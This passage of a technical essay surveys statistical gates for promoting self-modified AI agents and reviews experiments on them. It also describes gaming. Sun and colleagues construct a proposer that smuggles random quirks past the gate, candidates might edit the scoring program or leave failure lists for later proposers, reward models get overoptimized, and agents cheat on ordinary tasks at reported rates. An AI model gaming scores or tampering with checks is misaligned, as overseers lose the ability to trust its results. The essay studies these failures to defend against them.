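An *error budget* is the total probability of any false promotion that the operator allows over a whole run. Wu and colleagues use one in the Statistical Gödel Machine, or SGM, which replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The simplest version calculates a lower limit for the candidate's true gain and promotes the candidate only if the limit is above zero:

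lower limit = measured gain − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

In this Hoeffding limit, n is the number of paired comparisons, a and b are the smallest and largest possible differences on one comparison, and δ is the error allowed for this test. On pass/fail tasks, a is −1 and b is 1.

For a run of B rounds, SGM gives round t the share δ/(t × H), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/B, so the shares add up to δ. With a budget of 5 percent and 50 rounds, H is about 4.5, so round 1 gets 1.1 percent and round 50 gets 0.022 percent. On 2,000 bug reports, a candidate would need a measured gain of more than 6.7 points in round 1 and 9.2 points in round 50. A share 50 times smaller raises the required gain by only about a third, because the gain depends on the share through the square root of a logarithm.

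Most candidates fail the initial screening test, so a schedule that uses part of the budget in every round wastes much of it. Wu and colleagues therefore also propose using the budget only when a candidate reaches the full confirmation test. They tested this by adding an artificial gain of 4 points to candidates at confirmation. The improvement passed in round 1 under the new schedule but never passed under the ordinary one. However, confirmation tests took place in rounds 1, 5 and 6 under the new schedule and in rounds 3 to 6 under the ordinary one, so their timing may explain part of the difference.

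The guarantee covers one test per round. SGM's published procedure can test several candidates in a round, which would require dividing that round's share of the error budget among them. It also accepts a candidate that passes either the lower-limit test or a betting test, and having two chances to pass can double the probability of a wrong acceptance. The proposer also sees the outcomes of earlier tests, so if later rounds reuse the same tasks, new candidates can depend on earlier results in a way the error budget doesn't cover.

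Wu and colleagues limit the chance of making even one false promotion, rather than the proportion of promotions that are false, because a mistakenly promoted model stays in the system and becomes the standard for the next candidate. This argument is weaker where rollback is easy and a useless change does little harm. ZayxShawn tried a rule meant to limit the proportion, but it was so strict that it sometimes missed the only real improvement available.

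### A betting test that never resets

By default, SGM uses a betting test instead of the Hoeffding limit. In the procedure as printed in October 2025, the imaginary gambler starts the run with wealth of 1 and carries over whatever wealth it has from one candidate to the next. The gate promotes a candidate if the wealth is at least 1/δ after that candidate's comparisons. Wu and colleagues claim that the chance of ever promoting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is at most δ.

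That claim is true if no candidate in the run is better than the incumbent, because then every bet is fair or unfavourable and Ville's inequality applies to the whole series. It fails once a real improvement appears. Suppose δ is 0.05, so the threshold is 20, and a much better candidate raises the wealth from 1 to 80 and becomes the incumbent. The next candidate is worse and cuts the wealth to 25. The gate still promotes it, because the wealth accumulated in the previous candidate's test keeps the total above 20.

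Carrying wealth over can also block good candidates. If a series of poor candidates has reduced the wealth to 0.1, the next good one has to multiply it by 200 to reach the threshold, compared with 20 from a fresh start. Because SGM bets the whole stake every time, a single loss on a pass/fail task would stop every later candidate from passing the betting test.

The fix is to reset the wealth to 1 for every candidate, as PACE does, and raise the threshold to 1 divided by that candidate's share of the error budget. The flaw doesn't affect SGM's main image-recognition results, because those promotions depended only on the lower limits.

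### REUSE: covering every possible history

Sun and colleagues' gate, REUSE, uses the same evaluation set throughout the run. It reports only which candidate it promoted, if any, so the proposer receives no scores or task results from that set. The proposer can experiment freely on separate development data.

Even these decisions carry some information about the evaluation set, so later candidates still depend on it a little. REUSE accounts for this by counting every comparison that could arise. If the starting agent, the development data and the proposer's random choices are fixed, the eight candidates for round 1 are determined before anyone looks at the evaluation set. Round 2 has nine possible histories, because the gate either promoted one of the eight or rejected them all. Each history determines an incumbent and eight new candidates, so there are 72 possible comparisons in that round.

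Continuing in this way produces a huge tree of comparisons, none of which depends on the evaluation set, so the paired sign test is valid for each one. The real run follows one path through the tree, determined by the evaluation set. If the error probabilities over the whole tree sum to at most 5 percent, the chance of an error on the real path is also at most 5 percent, however the proposer uses the decisions.

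The gate therefore needs the number of comparisons at each stage. Suppose p promotions have happened before round t. They could have fallen in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, which gives C(t−1, p) combinations, and each could have gone to any of K candidates, which gives a factor of Kᵖ. There are K candidates to test now, so the number of possible comparisons is C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹. REUSE divides the error among them:

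δ = α × w × v / (C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹)

Here α is the total error budget. The weight w = 1/(t(t+1)) divides it over rounds, and v = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) divides it over the possible numbers of promotions. Each set of weights adds up to 1. Adding δ over every comparison in the tree cancels the denominator and leaves at most α. So with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the underlying task.

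This example assumes a budget of 5 percent, eight candidates per round, and candidates that differ from the incumbent on 10 percent of tasks. In round 1, w and v are both 1/2, so each comparison gets 0.05 × 1/4 ÷ 8, or about 0.0016. In round 50, after three promotions, there are 18,424 ways to place the promotions and 8⁴ ways to choose the candidates, so there are about 75 million possible comparisons.

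| Stage of the run | Error for each comparison | Wins needed out of 200 | Smallest detectable gain, 2,000 tasks | Smallest detectable gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.0016 | 123 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Round 50, no promotions so far | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 135 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Round 50, three promotions so far | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 154 | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |

The detectable gains come from the approximate formula √(2dL/n), so they are slightly above the exact cut-offs. The sign test uses half of each error share.

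The candidate with 115 wins and 85 losses passed a one-off test but would fail even in round 1. Three promotions make later tests stricter than 49 rejections do, because each promotion multiplies the number of possible histories by the number of candidates that could have been promoted. The proposer also learns more from a promotion than from a routine rejection.

The company can detect smaller gains if it uses the evaluation set less often. In ten of Sun and colleagues' 200-round runs, the proposer built up its changes on development data, and the gate used the evaluation set only about four times per run. If the fourth use follows three promotions and tests a single candidate, the smallest detectable gain on 2,000 tasks is about 3.1 points.

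Collecting new tasks for every round would remove adaptive dependence. With 2,000 new bug reports each time, the smallest detectable gain in round 50 would be about 3.7 points, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. But 50 such rounds would use 100,000 reports. If the company put all of them into one evaluation set and reused it under REUSE, the smallest detectable gain after three promotions would be about 0.8 points, but every candidate would have to attempt all 100,000 tasks.

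The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the evaluation set must be independent of the starting agent, the development data and the proposer's random choices. A public benchmark that was in the starting model's training data breaks this condition before the run begins. Second, the decisions must be the only information that leaves the evaluation. An engineer who looks at the scores and suggests what to try next gives the proposer information that the calculation doesn't account for.

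### What the certificates record

Both systems also provide certificates that an auditor can check later. An SGM certificate gives the statistical evidence for one decision, such as a lower limit on the gain. REUSE adds up the lower limits from all its promotions to get a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement since the start. A simpler certificate could record only that a candidate passed and how much of the error budget its test used. An auditor could then check that total use stayed within the budget, but would not learn how much the agent had improved.

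The running total in REUSE is valid but very cautious. In ten runs on a classification task, the final system was on average 6.38 points more accurate than the original on separate data, while the certificate guaranteed only 0.74 points. The total subtracts a margin for uncertainty at each promotion, and these margins add up. Sun and colleagues also describe a direct comparison between the current and original systems, which subtracts only one margin but needs its own error budget and an allowance for the possible histories.

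### Whether the rising standard is necessary

Sun and colleagues argue that the strict tests late in a run are not a weakness of this particular calculation. They construct a proposer that cheats even though it sees only the promotion decisions.

Each of the proposer's candidates combines a tiny real improvement with a random quirk, which raises the score on some tasks and lowers it on others, with no effect on average. The proposer sets the size of the real improvement so that the gate will promote the candidate only if its quirk suits the evaluation set. After enough promotions, the proposer submits a final candidate that applies all the successful quirks a second time and adds no real improvement. This candidate scores higher on the evaluation set but the same on the real task.

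A gate can resist this only if its standard rises fast enough. Sun and colleagues measure the standard by L, the logarithm of the odds against a lucky pass. They prove that, for a broad class of gates, L must grow at least about as fast as P × ln(Kt/P), where P is the number of promotions. If L stays below that rate by a fixed proportion, the proposer will almost certainly obtain a false promotion in a long run with a large enough evaluation set. Raising L by the same amount after every promotion isn't enough. REUSE's standard grows at about the necessary rate.

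The proof uses graded scores and a class of gates that doesn't strictly include REUSE, so a less demanding rule for pass/fail tasks may exist. Real proposers may also be much less adversarial. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary Bonferroni gate that showed the proposer every score also made no false promotions, so the experiments don't show that covering all the histories was necessary for that proposer.

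### Limiting which models the system can reach

REUSE allows any candidate but restricts what the proposer learns, whereas Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) restrict the candidates in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They ask when a system that rewrites itself keeps the basic guarantee of learning theory, which is that, given enough examples, its error will probably be close to the lowest possible within its family of models. The same number of examples must be enough whatever distribution the data come from.

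The answer depends on the *capacity* of the family. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A classifier that separates points on a line with a polynomial of degree d can give any labels to d + 1 points. With 100 training examples, a polynomial of degree 99 can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect match is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything. An agent that raises the degree whenever doing so improves the fit will eventually reach a degree this high.

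The theorem is that the guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the set of all models the agent could reach has a VC dimension below some fixed limit. With such a limit, the standard results of learning theory apply to the whole set. Without one, the set can match arbitrary labels on any number of examples, and no fixed amount of data is enough for every distribution. Limiting each stage separately isn't enough, because the set of all programs can match arbitrary labels even though no single program can.

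Wang and colleagues set two conditions for replacing the approved model. The candidate must come from a family of limited capacity, chosen before anyone sees the validation data, and its measured error must be lower than the approved model's by at least 2ε + τ. The allowance ε is large enough to cover the difference between measured and true error for every model in the family at once. Each replacement then reduces the true error by at least τ. If τ is 1 point and the error could fall by at most 20 points, the system can make at most 20 replacements.

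This gate can reuse its validation data indefinitely, and the proposer can see all the scores, because the allowance already covers every candidate it could choose. (An appendix asks for new data if validation results influence the proposals, but the proof covers that case too as long as the proposals stay within the family.)

The disadvantage is that a candidate needs a large gain to pass the gate. The allowance is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where K is now the capacity limit and n is the number of validation tasks. Suppose the company freezes the coding agent's weights and lets the proposer choose among about a million combinations of settings. The capacity is then at most 20, since a million models can't produce more than about a million different sets of labels. With 10,000 tasks, δ set to 5 percent and the formula's unspecified constant set to 1, a candidate would need a gain of about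 10 points. With the same number of tasks, REUSE could detect a gain of 2.6 points in round 50 after three promotions.

If the proposer could change billions of weights, the capacity would be so large that practically nothing could pass. Freezing the main model and training only a small add-on would reduce the capacity. But if the proposer can also write code of any length around the model, freezing the weights doesn't limit the capacity.

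The theorem concerns a worst-case guarantee. Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often do far better on new data than worst-case theory predicts. A system with unlimited capacity may therefore keep improving in practice, but this theory can't guarantee that it will.

### Where the guarantees stop applying

All of these results assume that the evaluation tasks represent the real work and that the work stays the same. If customers start using a new programming language, a model that really is better on last year's bug reports may be worse on this year's. Promotions can also change the work. Once the agent fixes the easy bugs automatically, the remaining reports will be harder than those in the evaluation set.

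Correlated data can make false promotions much more common. If the test data consist of only 200 distinct bugs in ten wordings each, the true standard error can be about three times the calculated one. Wu and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in suggesting that SGM's certificates remain valid, though conservative, when data are correlated or drift over time. Wang and colleagues are more careful, and state that changing or interdependent data need different methods.

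The guarantees also apply only to the score the company chose. If a candidate repairs more bugs but also deletes more files, REUSE will correctly certify it as an improvement in repairs. Sun and colleagues leave safety and cost for future work. The company could add a safety test and require candidates to pass both, though more good candidates would then fail. It wouldn't need to divide the allowed error between the two tests, because an unsafe candidate would have to pass the safety test whatever its repair score.

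The calculations assume that the recorded scores are correct. They don't apply if a candidate can edit the scoring program, or leave a file in the test environment listing the tasks it failed for the next proposer to read. Wang and colleagues call the condition that rules this out *gate integrity*. It requires that the gate stay fixed, or that every permitted change to it preserve the same limit on capacity. The rule for approving those changes then needs protection too, and they don't claim to have fully solved this regress.

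## Experiments with agents that modify themselves

The guarantees in the previous section hold against the worst possible proposer. Ordinary proposers may do much less damage, but researchers can only find out by running them. The most useful experiments change only the promotion rule and check every promotion on tasks that were not used to decide it.

### Prompt edits scored on 40 problems

ZayxShawn ran this comparison on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The models' weights stayed frozen, but in each round a separate language model suggested one edit to the agent's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every task. The agents solved school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The promotion rules used the same 40 problems in every round, and ZayxShawn audited each promotion on 120 separate problems.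 A promotion counted as false if accuracy on the audit problems did not rise.

In one version of the experiment, the starting prompt contained an instruction that made the agent much worse at arithmetic, so deleting it was a large, known improvement. ZayxShawn compared PACE, his betting test, with the usual rule of keeping any edit that raises the score, over five runs for each model.

| Model | Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions | Final gain, with standard deviation between runs |
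|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Any higher score | 3.4 | 42% | 57 ± 3 points |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 ± 4 points |
| 3 billion | Any higher score | 3.0 | 30% | 54 ± 30 points |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 ± 4 points |

The false promotions had no visible effect on the final accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the usual rule sometimes kept an edit that caused a large drop in accuracy, so its results varied widely. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the 20-point difference in the averages could still be due to chance, since there were only five runs.

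PACE promoted only five edits for each model. Zero false promotions out of five is consistent with a false-promotion rate as high as 45 percent, so the table is much better evidence against the usual rule than for PACE. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did exactly as well, but betting could stop early and needed about 18 percent fewer evaluations than the usual rule. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement, PACE gained 14 points and the usual rule gained 18, although 17 percent of the usual rule's promotions were harmful.

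The other version contained no large improvement for the agent to find, and the agent's answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next. ZayxShawn ran it three times for each model. The usual rule promoted between 13 and 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100 percent of them were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The largest lost none although all its promotions were false, which is possible because an edit that makes no difference also counts as false. PACE apparently promoted two edits in all nine runs, one with the smallest model and one with the middle one, and both were false.

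Results were similar on a second arithmetic benchmark and a science quiz. But when the agent had neither a planted handicap nor random answers, both rules promoted almost nothing. The high rates of false promotion therefore depend on a noisy score and a proposer that keeps finding edits that happen to score well.

### Two hundred rounds on one evaluation set

Sun and colleagues ran a longer experiment to test REUSE, their gate for a fixed evaluation set. The task was to predict from map data whether a patch of forest was of one particular type. In each of 200 rounds, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters proposed up to eight changes to a program that learns to make this prediction. Each proposal could change at most two settings, such as the learning rate or the choice of input columns.

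The program trained on 50,000 examples, and the proposer could see results on 20,000 development examples. The gates used an evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and another 50,000 showed whether each promotion was a real improvement. Each rule was run 30 times with each evaluation set size.

| Promotion rule | Final gain, 2,000 examples | Promotions per run, 2,000 examples | False promotions, 2,000 examples | Final gain, 10,000 examples |
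|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the round, if above the incumbent | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 of 390 | 7.19 points |
| Paired test, 5 percent error per candidate | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 of 193 | 7.23 points |
| Paired test, error budget split evenly over 1,600 tests | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 points |

The worst rate of false promotion, 20.7 percent, came from a rule that built each round's candidates on one of the four highest scorers so far, chosen at random.

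The second row of the table shows surprisingly few false promotions, only four in 30 runs. If every candidate had been exactly as good as the incumbent, a 5 percent test would have passed about 80 of them in each run. Most candidates were probably worse by a clear margin, which made them easy to reject. The system also stored the results for each configuration, so proposing the same one again didn't give it another chance to pass by luck.

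### Why the careless rule finished level

The tie between REUSE and the best-of-round rule suggests that false promotions did little lasting harm in this task. The worst one under the best-of-round rule lost 0.89 points, and the rule's average promotion gained about half a point, so one or two good changes could make up for a bad one. The proposer could also change a bad setting back.

A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues deliberately weakened the development screen so that more poor candidates reached the promotion test, and compared REUSE with a version that promoted every candidate it received. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the incumbent. The version without the test made six false promotions in ten runs, but its final gain was not measurably different from that of REUSE.

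False promotions did cause more turnover. The best-of-round rule replaced the incumbent 13 times per run, compared with about three for REUSE. The extra replacements hardly matter if replacement is automatic and reversible, but they matter a great deal to a bank whose staff must review every new model, or to customers who have to adapt to each one.

However, the tie doesn't isolate the effect of the promotion rule, because only REUSE built up a draft on the development data and sent it to the gate after it had passed a first check there. This was a considerable advantage, since the development set was ten times larger than the smaller evaluation set. When REUSE instead tested a candidate in every round without building a draft, it promoted 30 candidates in 30 runs instead of 97, and still made no false promotions.

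Four of the 30 REUSE runs with 2,000 evaluation examples raised the average by gaining between 9.7 and 10.8 points. The other 26 averaged about 6.5, and most REUSE runs did slightly worse than the typical best-of-round run. No run of any competing rule gained more than 7.44 points with either size of evaluation set. REUSE probably produced the larger gains because a draft could combine several changes before the gate tested it.

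### Why the even split did so badly

The even split gives each of the 1,600 possible tests an error allowance of about 0.003 percent, so a candidate must beat the incumbent by about four standard errors. With 2,000 examples, that means a gain of 2 to 3 percentage points if the two differ on 5 to 10 percent of them. Few edits to one or two settings improve accuracy that much. Because every candidate started from the incumbent, small gains that the gate rejected could not add up. Ten of the 30 runs never promoted a candidate.

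REUSE avoided this problem by combining small gains into larger candidates and testing only about four of them per run. Its first test could use an error allowance of about 0.6 percent, 200 times the even split's. After three promotions, its fourth test still had twice the even split's allowance.

With 10,000 examples, the even split needed a gain of only about 1 point, and it reached 6.90. The method is therefore workable with enough data, but it is a poor choice when the evaluation set is small and the proposer makes small changes.

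### An accepted change and a rejected one

Wu and colleagues tested their gate, SGM, mainly on changes to how image classifiers are trained. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 categories, only the sixth of ten rounds of proposals passed. It changed two training settings and raised average accuracy from 56.05 to 61.56 percent over 30 training runs.

The accepted recipe then became the incumbent, but the results table lists the incumbent at 57.45 percent in the next four rounds. Wu and colleagues don't explain the drop of about 4 points.

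The most natural explanation is training length. Quick screening runs lasted 3 to 20 passes through the data, and confirmation runs lasted 8 to 60. If the later figure comes mainly from screening runs, the accepted recipe would score lower because it had less training.

This explanation doesn't account for the incumbent's score, which is listed as 56.05 at both stages even though longer training should have improved it too. The software may have reused a stored result, since one version of the published procedure passes a cache of incumbent results to the comparison. If so, the 5.51-point gain comes from comparing a long run of the new recipe with a short run of the old one. With equal training, the gain would be closer to 1.4 points (57.45 minus 56.05).

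This is only a guess based on the figures. The row for the last four rounds is also inconsistent, because its best proposal is 0.17 points below the listed incumbent but the smallest listed loss is 0.40. The row probably mixes several kinds of run. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a 4-point drop, because repeated runs on the easier CIFAR-10 benchmark had a standard deviation of at most about 0.7 points.

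On ImageNet-100, which has larger pictures, the gate rejected a change that had scored 2.9 points better in screening. The change reduced the artificial mixing of training pictures, which makes learning harder but often improves the final result. In the confirmation runs, which were more than twice as long as the screening runs, the new recipe scored 72.62 percent and the incumbent 76.65 percent. The early lead may have been partly luck, but the longer training may also have contributed to the reversal, because a short screen can favour recipes that learn fast over recipes that end up better.

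For the rejected change, Wu and colleagues report a measured difference of −4.03 points and a lower limit of −1.91, but a lower limit can't be above the measured value. The figures make sense if the software capped each difference at half a point and gave the limit as a multiple of that cap. If so, the certificate for the accepted CIFAR-100 change guarantees a gain of only about 0.3 points.

Capping also appears to affect the result for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The gate accepted a change with individual gains of 165 to 1,345 points, although the assumed maximum was 600. A cap makes the Hoeffding limit usable with few runs, but it also makes a disastrous run count no more than a moderately bad one. A candidate could therefore pass because it usually gained a little, even if its average was worse.

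### What small models and narrow tasks leave out

In PACE, REUSE and SGM, the proposer was separate from what it changed. A bad promotion could not make the proposer worse at proposing changes, so these experiments did not test for errors that compound when an agent writes its own successor.

The percentages don't carry over to other systems either. The share of false promotions depends on how often the proposer finds real improvements and how noisy the score is, and a score based on 40 problems is very noisy. Benchmarks for larger agents tend to be small because the tasks are longer and more expensive. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, has only 89 command-line tasks. If a candidate and the incumbent differ on nine of them, the candidate has to win eight to pass a sign test at the 5 percent level. That is a gain of almost 8 percentage points, which few single changes will produce.

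None of the three experiments measured rare accidents. Changing a classifier's settings also gives a proposer much less opportunity to exploit the scoring program than writing code does.

### Keeping the weaker versions

A gate that accepts only improvements can block changes that help only in combination. For example, a coding agent might benefit from a new search tool only if it also gets instructions for using it. If the changes are tested separately, a strict gate rejects the tool because it confuses the agent without the instructions, and rejects the instructions because they refer to a tool that doesn't exist.

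*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. The archive starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

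Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many children are less likely. Every agent has some chance of becoming a parent, so the system can return to an old idea after a better one stops producing improvements. The agents cannot change the archive's rules.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The underlying language models stayed the same. The final scores are probably a little too high because they are the best from many agents on the benchmarks that guided the search, but luck can't explain the 30-point gain on SWE-bench.

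Zhang and colleagues also tested the system without each of its two main ideas. In one comparison, the original agent wrote all the changes, so better agents could not improve the process. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on its latest version. The full system did better than both.

The second comparison shows that an archive is better than no selection at all, but it doesn't test whether an archive is better than a strict gate, which keeps only the winner. A system that always builds on its latest version will continue from a bad change, whereas a strict gate would return to the best version so far.

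Sun and colleagues did compare these approaches, but on the forest task and without self-modification. They chose parents by the Darwin machine's method and promoted any candidate that scored higher than the incumbent. With 2,000 evaluation examples, the final gain was 3.89 points, compared with 7.04 when every candidate built on the incumbent. Two other archive methods gained 6.72 and 6.46 points.

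The copied formula helps explain the poor result. A configuration with a 7-point gain starts out about ten times as likely to become a parent as one with no gain. But after nine turns as a parent, it is only about as likely to be chosen again as an unused configuration with no gain, and a long run produces many of those. The proposer therefore spent much of its time on weak configurations. The forest task also seems to reward a series of small improvements, so there is little benefit in going through a worse version to reach a better one, though this may well be different when an agent's code is being rewritten.

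### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, developed by a team at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, selects parents more deliberately. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), its central measure combines the results of an agent and all its descendants, together called a *clade*. An agent with a mediocre score can be a good parent if its descendants do well.

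The machine chooses between clades by *Thompson sampling*. It makes a random guess at each clade's true success rate, based on the successes and failures so far, and expands the clade with the highest guess. The guesses vary widely for clades with little data, so the machine still expands those clades sometimes.

Suppose agent A solves 40 percent of tasks and agent B solves 30 percent, but A's clade (A and its descendants) has solved 30 out of 100 tasks and B's has solved 45 out of 100. A strict gate would keep A. Thompson sampling with no prior preference would choose B's clade about 99 times in 100.

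The designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. The connection is natural because Schmidhuber's machine also has to compare a rewrite with the prospect of finding a better one later. In practice, though, the system can estimate the measure only from the descendants it has already produced. Early bad luck can make a promising clade look poor, and every estimate requires producing and testing more agents.

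An archive doesn't have to weaken the gate that protects live use. A company could let its proposer develop weak versions in a sandbox for months and still require any version that reaches customers to beat the incumbent. The gate could also test several changes together, which would solve the problem of the search tool and its instructions. REUSE did something similar with its drafts, and its four exceptional runs suggest this can help. The disagreement is therefore about which versions the proposer may build on, because requiring strict superiority is sensible for adoption but hinders exploration.

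### Tests written by the agent itself

All of these systems got their test answers from outside. Many real tasks come without such answers, so an agent may have to write its own tests. The title of a 2026 paper by Guo and colleagues states its conclusion: *Self-authored verification is unreliable in heuristic self-improving agents*. Sun and colleagues list this work among the methods that use a sealed audit, an evaluation kept away from the agent.

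For example, a customer might ask for invoices with the newest first, and the agent might misread this as oldest first. It then writes code that sorts them in the wrong order and a test that expects that order, so the code passes. More tests based on the same misunderstanding won't expose the mistake.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. A *harness* is everything around a language model that turns it into an agent, including its prompts, tools, memory and control program. In *harness evolution*, a model reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites the harness. The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini), with two runs of each method.

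Without access to the test results, the agents had to judge their own work. After five rounds of evolution, the average score was 67.4 percent, slightly below the original harness's 68.2 percent. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7 percent. But when the models made five separate attempts at each task with the original harness and picked the one they thought best, the average rose to 72.3 percent.

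Self-assessment therefore helped the model choose between finished answers but not decide how to change the agent. Deciding on a change is harder because the model has to work out why an attempt failed and find a change that also helps on other tasks. A bad change to the harness also affects every task, rather than just the one being answered.

### Whether the gains transfer

The same experiment also tested harness evolution with access to the test results. The average score for a single attempt rose 2.1 points, from 67.6 to 69.7 percent, which is within the ordinary variation between runs. The original harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4 percent in one set of runs and 56.9 percent in another, with no change to the agent.

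Evolution looked much better, averaging 79.0 percent, when a task counted as solved if any of its five attempts succeeded. But five independent attempts with the original harness reached 82.0 percent, and repeatedly revising the same answer reached 87.1 percent. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from having more attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a better harness should improve results on the first attempt.

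In Lu's formula-repair program, feedback only made the search faster, whereas allowing the program to edit every part of the formula increased the number of problems it could solve from 81 to 2,187. Either change could raise a benchmark score measured with a fixed budget.

A company should give the new model and the approved one the same amount of computation when comparing them. If the new model uses five times as much, the approved one should get five attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments compared the system only with two variants of itself, so they don't show how much the original agent could have gained from repeated attempts alone.

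Wang, Zhu and colleagues also evolved harnesses on some tasks and tested them on others, and found that the gains generalized only to a limited extent. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, report that the features their system discovered also helped with other models and benchmarks. The starting points may explain the difference. The Darwin machine began with a deliberately bare agent, so it could gain from generally useful features such as better editing tools. The Terminal-Bench experiment began with a harness that already solved about 68 percent of the tasks, so there may have been fewer such improvements left to find.

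Games were an exception. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, evolving a harness for each game scored 80 percent higher than repeated revision with a fixed harness and the same budget. On the games in another benchmark, EdgeBench, the advantage was 11 percent. These tasks are long, give detailed feedback and leave much room for improvement. But each harness was tested on the game it was built for, so the results are evidence of adaptation to individual games. A company that wants one agent for many jobs would still need to test it on new ones.

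Overfitting to a particular sample of a task is a different problem from poor transfer between tasks, and the evidence on it is more encouraging. *What fits (into few tokens) doesn't overfit*, the 2026 study of AI research agents by Bertran, Roth and Wu that Sun and colleagues cite, found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. The title suggests that compression is the reason. There are relatively few short descriptions, so a candidate that can be described briefly is less likely to match the test set by luck.

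The forest experiment fits this pattern. With 2,000 evaluation examples, the best-of-round rule overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points out of about 7.5, despite 200 rounds of reuse and a proposer with access to every score. With 10,000 examples, the overstatement was 0.15 points. Yet 19 percent of the rule's promotions were false with the smaller evaluation set and 17 percent with the larger one, so a system's overall score can be fairly accurate even when many of the individual promotions behind it were false.

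## When the candidate games or recognises the test

A candidate that wins by luck loses its advantage as the evaluation set grows. But a candidate can keep an undeserved advantage over any number of tasks if it raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure, or if it recognises the test and behaves differently than it would in real use.

### How a rising score can hide a falling one

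Many tasks have no exact answer to check against, so developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The score it gives an answer is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system optimises hard against such a proxy.

Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score (the "gold" reward) as the truth. They used its judgements on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest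 proxy score. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model itself towards higher proxy scores.

With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward R followed a simple curve:

R = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. The constant α is the initial rate of gain, and β determines how quickly the proxy's faults cancel that gain. The curve for reinforcement learning has β × log d in place of βd.

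With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, choosing the best of about 150 answers gives the highest gold reward, 1.0, while choosing the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Part of the gap between proxy score and true quality comes from selection alone. If the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and the two vary equally, then on average half of a high scorer's apparent advantage is error. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the best of 10 candidates would on average score 2.2 and have a true quality of 1.1. The best of 1,000 would score 4.6 and have a true quality of 2.3, so the gap doubles even though true quality improves.

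Errors of this kind therefore can't explain why the gold reward eventually fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must follow a different pattern or that something else is also going wrong. A likely reason is that strong selection finds answers unlike any the proxy learned from, so its scores for them are unreliable. Searches like the Darwin Gödel Machine's apply the same kind of selection pressure, because they produce many agents and favour the high scorers.

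More test tasks wouldn't help here, because the same proxy would score the new answers wrongly in the same way. Larger proxies and more training comparisons both raised gold rewards, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training early, though that result may depend on the training settings.

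*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, one of the easiest features to exploit, didn't remove the overoptimization. A company can't work out from these results how much preference data it needs, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for that.

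### Cheating by current agents

When an agent's score overstates how well it did a task, the reason is often cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. The rate was 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

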